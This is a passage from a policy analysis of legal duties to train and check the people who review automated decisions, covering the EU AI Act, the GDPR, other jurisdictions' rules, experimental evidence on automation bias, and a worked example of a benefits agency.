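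The recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, mention the burden on smaller companies and complaints that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation.

The change probably matters less for reviewers than it seems. Neither version required an employer to show that its staff could catch a system's errors, and a lecture followed by a quiz might have satisfied both. The new wording mainly clarifies that an employer does not break the law just because one employee learned little.

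Article 26(2), which the Omnibus did not amend, still requires reviewers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence. According to a recital of the AI Act, this includes an adequate level of AI literacy. The benefits agency will therefore have to meet a standard for its caseworkers that Article 4 no longer sets for staff in general.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 along with most other duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

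If the agency's software is already in use before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the agency and the software company have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. That deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities. A private company with recruitment software of the same age may never have to comply unless the developer significantly changes the design. This exemption covers every copy of the same model, including any the company buys after December 2027.

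The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product-safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission may then limit several duties, including the provider's oversight duties in Article 14. This could affect X-ray software that counts as a medical device. The Commission cannot use this power to limit the duties in Article 26, so a hospital would still have to choose trained people to oversee the software.

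### Guidance, standards and the EDPS's list

The Act leaves much of the detail to guidance. Under the new Article 4, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to support AI literacy, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

Harmonised standards could have more effect. A company that follows one of these technical specifications is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to request standards for the duties of deployers as well as the requirements for systems. A standard could therefore describe both how a benefits agency should train its caseworkers and what the software company should put in its manual. In July 2026, the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed.

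The EDPS gave more specific advice in its 2025 paper on human oversight, although it offered no legal interpretation. It recommended that training cover at least:

- how the system works, what it can do and where its limits lie
- examples of its failures and how to respond to them
- the procedure for approving or rejecting output, and the tools for correcting it
- the purpose of the review, including whether to watch more closely for false alarms or for missed cases
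- criteria for a good decision where there is no clear right answer

The list matches the evidence much more closely than a general course on AI would. For example, the advice about false alarms and missed cases could help a reviewer set a sensible response threshold.

The EDPS supports its advice about failures by citing the Berlin experiment in which students practised with missed alarms. That experiment is weaker support than it appears. The EDPS's example of a failure is a system giving an incorrect recommendation, and practice with missed alarms had no visible effect on how often students followed incorrect recommendations. The experiment also did not test whether reading a list of examples works as well as practice.

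### What the duty of awareness leaves out

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. A warning gives people this awareness, but in Skitka's experiment, students who had just been warned and instructed to verify still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

Other parts of the Act come closer to some of the other kinds of training.

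| Kind of training | Closest wording in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Warning about automation bias | Remain aware of automation bias, Article 14(4)(b) |
| Information about the system's errors | Understand its capacities and limitations, Article 14(4)(a) |
| Practice with failures, or planted errors | None |
| Accountability instructions | None |
| Skill in checking output | Interpret the output correctly, Article 14(4)(c); necessary competence, Article 26(2) |

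Article 14(4)(a) of the Act also requires providers to enable overseers to monitor the system and detect anomalies. But it does not specify what share of errors a reviewer should detect, how many correct decisions she may overturn, or how to measure either.

In the invented benefits agency example, the scepticism course increased the agency's total errors, but it arguably fits the clause on automation bias better than the income course does.

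Lawmakers have reasons not to write a detection rate into the law. A reasonable rate for obvious errors in tax records would be unreasonable for faint tumours, and an employer could meet any fixed rate by telling its reviewers to reject more decisions. A rule would also have to limit wrongly overturned decisions and specify the kind of errors in the test. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for requiring a test of whether oversight works. The law could require such a test without setting the same pass mark for every system.

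### Is the automation bias clause enforceable?

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, as far as they know, the clause is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it puts the duty on the provider, when the deployer should bear it instead or as well. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the reviewer's workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. For example, a software company can put a warning in the manual, but the agency using the software decides how many claims each caseworker reviews a day.

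Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that its training requirement should be read to cover the bias because Article 14 treats it as important. This reading is plausible, but a court seems unlikely to settle the question soon because the duties do not yet apply.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as only a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider cannot know that its measures work without checking. On their view, evidence that reviewers still show automation bias could count against the provider.

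Such evidence would be hard to obtain. If the caseworker approves one wrong decision, the software may have influenced her, or she may have misread the payslip and would have made the same mistake without the software. It usually takes many decisions to tell the difference. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the training materials and check the recorded times of decisions for signs of inattention.

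Recorded times would show if a reviewer had approved forty files in a minute, but they would be less useful for detecting someone who opened every document without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did with their gauges.

The parties may not agree on which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider defines fairness as inviting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the provider's test. A reviewer might still reasonably consider the selection fair, since selecting one more woman would make the rates equal and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If the reviewer accepts the list, it is unclear whether she has made an error, let alone one caused by automation bias.

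The best reply to this criticism is that awareness is only one part of Article 14. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26(2) then requires the deployer to give reviewers authority and support as well as training. Several of these requirements address causes of error that a warning cannot. For example, a screen that displays the payslip total next to the software's income figure makes checking quicker, and a caseworker with real authority has less reason to fear overruling the software.

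This reply answers the charge that the Act relies on awareness alone, but it is less convincing on enforcement, because the Act also gives no measure for "effective", "authority" or "support". The EDPS gives an example of formal authority that meant little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A regulator could object to all of this under Article 26(2), but only if it looked beyond the advisers' job descriptions.

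Under Article 14(5), deployers also may not act on a match from software that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

Separate checks could help if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose that each rejects 40% of wrong matches and 4% of correct ones, like the caseworker before training, and that their judgements are independent. Together they would stop 64% of the wrong matches and about 8% of the correct ones, which raises d′ from 1.50 to about 1.77. But both people see the same match from the same software, and if this leads them to make the same mistakes, the second check adds much less.

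Another gap is that some systems for the listed uses do not count as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that such a system poses no significant risk, for example because it only reviews assessments that people have already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can give even a supporting system a large influence on the decision, and that no authority checks the provider's conclusion in advance. The exception does not apply to systems that profile individuals, which always count as high-risk if their use is on the list. Software that predicts which claimants are likely to commit fraud would therefore probably count as high-risk.

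### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they would prevent an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

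The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. To measure performance as employees, they had the applicants add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure reliability as borrowers, they lent the applicants money that tripled in value and let them decide how much to repay. They used the results to build two kinds of AI system. The "generic" one used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" one did not use either characteristic.

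Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to use the fair system and 477 to use the generic system. Both systems showed a grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to it. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

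| | Without AI | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Favoured women | No clear preference | Favoured men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Bias not reduced | Disadvantaged Italians |

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but not very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Human review reduced the generic system's discrimination but did not prevent it, as the system still shifted the professionals' choices from favoring women to favoring men.

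The researchers warned people with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This warning resembles the information that Article 14 requires providers to supply, but the professionals still did not follow the generic system any less than the fair one. The experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect, because everyone with the generic system received it.

The professionals also had a reason to follow the generic system despite the message. The generic system predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% versus 85%), although the researchers did not test either on new applicants. People whose pay depended on performance could have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A course on automation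 bias would not resolve that conflict, and their employer would have to tell them whether performance or fairness comes first.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement supports this, and so does the finding that most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either system. The systems may still have had undue influence, since the generic one changed whom the professionals chose. The screen displayed all the available information, so the results do not show whether anyone neglected to check it.

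The experiment also shows a limit of the clause on automation bias, which covers relying on a system too much but not relying on it too little. The professionals partly overrode the fair system in favour of applicants they preferred, and a warning about over-reliance might have encouraged them to do so more often. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The policy report *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends providing such guidance, giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the final decisions for discrimination. The experiment did not test these measures, and since no participants were trained in oversight, its results do not show that training fails.

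### What data protection law asks of the reviewer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many of these decisions, whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as stopping a benefit payment does. The right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's agreement, they can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

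Article 22 does not mention training or automation bias. It affects reviewers indirectly, because an organisation that wants to avoid the rule by involving a person must be able to show that the decision was not solely automated. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the law is unclear about how much involvement is enough, and an outsider can rarely prove that a person really made the decision.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made a reviewer's signature less useful as a defence. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. The court considered the whole process of granting a loan and held that the score itself could count as an automated decision if the final decision rested decisively on it, even though someone at the bank could decide otherwise.

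Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. For example, a caseworker might complete her training, know about automation bias and have full authority to reject the software's flags, but approve every flag without opening a file. The EDPS similarly describes a process as automated in effect when people accept an output mainly because a system produced it.

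Regulators cannot tell whether this is happening just from how often reviewers agree with the software. An audit that the EDPS cites found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. An auditor would also need to know whether the officers disagreed in the right cases, which neither Article 22 nor the AI Act explicitly requires anyone to measure.

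## Training duties in other legal systems and how they could be tested

Governments outside the EU also expect people to catch errors in automated decisions. Some require organisations to train reviewers, while others ask whether a competent person really reviewed the decision.

| Rules | Who must comply | What they ask about reviewers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Training that increases with the system's impact | In force |
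| United States: memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Training and assessment of people who operate high-impact AI | Issued in April 2025, with a year to comply |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Operators that offer high-impact AI | Human supervision, including staff training | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| California: privacy regulations | Businesses | Reviewers who understand the output and can change the decision, or else extra duties apply | In effect since 1 January 2026, with duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
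| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Public bodies and companies | "Meaningful human involvement", or else safeguards apply | In force since February 2026, with guidance still in draft |

### Duties to provide training

Canada has the most graduated training duty. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess an automated decision system before using it. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that departments answer a questionnaire about the system's design, its data and the type of decision, and that their answers determine an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact).

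In the version of the Directive in force in April 2024, level 1 requires no training. At level 2, the department must have documentation on the system's design and functions. At level 3, staff must also complete training courses. At level 4, the courses must recur, and the department must have a way to verify that staff completed them. The department does not have to check what staff learned, even at level 4, which covers the systems that could do the most harm.

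Under the Directive, "the final decision must be made by a human" at levels 3 and 4. Appointing a reviewer does not exempt a department from the Directive. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them.

The US federal rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-25-21. Its minimum practices for AI that could have significant effects on the public include training and assessing the people who operate the system, so that they can interpret its output and act on it. An agency that cannot properly mitigate the risks "must cease the use of the AI". However, the memorandum sets no standard for how well operators must perform, so poor error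 detection would not clearly trigger this requirement.

South Korea's Act requires "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI and documents that confirm what the operator did, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The training duty comes from more detailed regulations. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* says that operators must train staff to understand a model's purpose, its limits and how to escalate a problem. Operators must also define when and how people can intervene.

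### Competent reviewers as an exemption

In California and the UK, having a competent reviewer mainly lets an organisation treat its decisions as human decisions and so avoid the rules for automated ones. An organisation without such a reviewer has not necessarily broken the law, but it must follow those rules.

California's privacy agency approved its regulations in July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a decision to fall outside them, a reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

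The test is whether the reviewer knows how to interpret the output. The National Law Review takes this to mean that companies must ensure reviewers are trained, but a business could meet the test by hiring someone who already knows how, and could fail it with someone who took a course and learned nothing. The state's privacy law covers businesses, so it would affect a company's recruiter but not a caseworker at a public benefits agency.

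The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data such as health records. The Act does not mention training, and it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

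The Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approved every output without reading it would still have had that opportunity.

Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that a reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". The reviewer should also take the relevant data into account and have the authority to alter the decision. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

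The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, describes both the guidance on automated decisions and a code of practice as forthcoming. Courts will have to take the code into account where relevant, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

The ICO has already applied its test to recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it had engaged with believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers saw the scores and chose the candidates. The evidence suggested that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In a case study, a manager has been trained to review every score but only glances at candidates marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, regardless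 of her training, though successful candidates in the same round may have had a proper review.

### Does any rule require reviewers to catch errors?

None of the five sets of rules appears to require an organisation to measure what share of wrong outputs its reviewers detect. The American memorandum comes closest by requiring agencies to assess operators, but it does not specify what the assessment should measure, so a quiz might satisfy it. Canada requires peer review of the system at levels 2 to 4, but not of the people who review its decisions.

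The UK regulator's audit toolkit mentions a direct test of reviewers but does not require it. ICO's *Human review* lists ways to meet its expectations, including adequate training, a manageable caseload and a log of each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why. It also includes target accuracy rates, but for the system rather than the reviewers. Its further "options to consider" include "mystery shopping" exercises, a form of planted error in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful.

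An override log is useful for investigating individual decisions, but the number of overrides is a poor measure of review quality. In the invented queue of 1,000 decisions, the caseworker overrode the software 58 times before training. Overrides rose to 120 after the scepticism course, which increased the agency's errors, and fell to 44 after the income course, which reduced them. An auditor who took frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful review would therefore prefer the scepticism course, even though it led to more errors.

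### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such rules assume an ability that people mostly lack. He examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

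Green first objects that the evidence does not support any of the three approaches. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people choose well which decisions to override, and he cites studies in which they usually did not. For example, American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. "Meaningful" review requires people to understand the system and weigh all the evidence, but he reports that explanations can make reviewers trust wrong advice more.

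His second objection is that if review does not work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe and helps the people who chose the system avoid blame. Green describes a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition software matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the software companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the police leadership and the companies more responsible because they put such a system into use.

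He finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion and required each score to come with a list of concerns about the tool, much like a warning to reviewers. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and the court's reasoning gives judges no way to tell when it should.

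Green accepts that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias and calls for more research on it, but he doubts that training can solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it. He argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

This is a strong objection to review of predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, because the judge cannot look up the answer. It is weaker for a caseworker checking an income figure. The software may be more accurate than she is overall, but she can still see from a payslip that it is wrong about this claimant. Green himself mentions the hotline screeners who overrode many wrong scores, and they could look up the correct records. His evidence therefore supports doubt about human oversight in general more than the view that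 people cannot review automated decisions of any kind.

### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, then consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on human judgement. If both the algorithm and human reviewers would contribute to decisions, the agency would have to show that people can oversee the algorithm and that using it improves decisions.

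He suggests starting with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap and can reveal problems in how people use the software. Experiments with staff like the agency's own would follow. The agency would adopt the software only if the results were good, and would keep monitoring how staff used it. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's written case in advance.

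The evidence on training is mixed enough to justify asking an agency for results from its own reviewers, whether or not Green's more sweeping claim about human ability is correct. Under the proposal, the agency would also have to state what those reviewers are supposed to achieve, which none of the five sets of rules requires.

One weakness is that the burden of proof falls mainly on the software. In uncertain cases, Green would by default leave decisions to people alone, without requiring the agency to show how accurate they are. If caseworkers get 80 of 1,000 claims wrong unaided and 68 wrong with software, delaying the software also harms claimants. A fair evaluation would measure accuracy both with and without the software. Because staff may check less carefully over time, monitoring after approval may matter more than the approval itself.

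### What imperfect review still offers

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a reviewer who catches 40% of errors is better than no reviewer, and that people affected by a decision need someone to appeal to.

A reviewer who catches errors can still do more harm than good by overturning correct decisions. Before training, the hypothetical caseworker overturned nearly two correct decisions for every error she caught, so her review would be worthwhile only if missing an error did about twice as much harm as overturning a correct decision.

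The argument about appeals is stronger, because errors are much more common among appeals than among ordinary decisions. Suppose 40 people ask for a review after the software refuses their claims, and 20 of those refusals were wrong. If the same caseworker still catches 40% of errors and overturns 4% of correct decisions, she will correct eight wrong refusals and reverse about one correct one. This time her review clearly helps, even though she is no better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones. Claimants may also bring documents that the software never had.

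In the UK, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes "human involvement", a person's part in making the decision, from "human intervention", a review that someone requests afterwards. An organisation could do one well and the other badly, so evidence about requested reviews does not show that routine human involvement works.

Green answers that appeals come after the harm and help only people who know about them and can manage the effort. In the example, twelve of the people wrongly refused would lose their appeals, and others would never appeal. Appeals also do not resolve his point about legitimacy. Although they show that reviewed software can be better than unreviewed software, the agency might never have bought the software if it had not expected reviewers to catch its errors.

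### Two compliance files for one agency

If a regulator asked the fictional benefits agency to show that its 40 caseworkers can oversee its software, the agency could send training attendance records or results showing how well the caseworkers detect the software's errors.

The attendance file contains the slides from a two-hour course, the date each caseworker took it, and signed statements that they understand automation bias. All 40 attended, and they averaged 92% on a quiz.

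The regulator can conclude from this file that the agency offered training and that its staff took it. The slides show whether the course covered the software's known weaknesses and the procedure for rejecting a decision. The records might satisfy a duty like Canada's, and they would show if an agency had trained nobody. But the file doesn't show what share of errors caseworkers catch or how often they overturn correct decisions.

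For the detection file, the agency randomly chose 20 of the 40 caseworkers to take the course first. It then mixed test cases into both groups' ordinary work for three months before the other 20 took the course. Each group received 500 decisions that the agency knew were wrong and 2,000 that senior staff had confirmed were correct. Half of the wrong decisions used an incorrect income, and half used an incorrect household size.

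| | Not yet trained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Income errors caught, of 250 | 125 | 175 |
| Household errors caught, of 250 | 75 | 75 |
| Correct decisions overturned, of 2,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Expected errors left per 1,000 ordinary claims | 68 | 63 |

The last row assumes that the software gets 5% of ordinary claims wrong, with equal numbers of the two kinds of error.

The regulator can conclude that the course probably worked. Trained caseworkers caught 50% of the errors, compared with 40% for the others, and did not overturn more correct decisions. The margin of error on this difference is about six percentage points, or somewhat more if caseworkers vary a lot in ability. All of the improvement was on income errors, so the regulator could ask the agency to add household errors to the course.

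The regulator can also see that review may still be doing more harm than good, which attendance records would not show. The software alone would leave 50 errors per 1,000 claims, but the trained caseworkers leave 63, because they catch 25 of those errors and overturn 38 correct decisions. Their review is worthwhile only if missing an error does more than one and a half times as much harm as overturning a correct decision. If the agency cannot justify that weighting, it could require a second caseworker to confirm each reversal, then test whether this reduces wrongful reversals without blocking too many correct ones.

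The regulator would have to inspect the test cases too, in case the agency had planted only obvious errors.

Neither file shows what happened to a particular claimant. If a claimant complains under UK law that nobody meaningfully reviewed her claim, a detection rate of 50% cannot show whether anyone did. The regulator would need a record of the decision on her claim, such as which documents the caseworker opened and why the caseworker agreed with the software.

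A small office with three caseworkers could not collect this many results in a reasonable time. Offices that use the same software could share test cases and combine their results. The combined results would show whether the course works in general, but a weak office could go unnoticed in the average.
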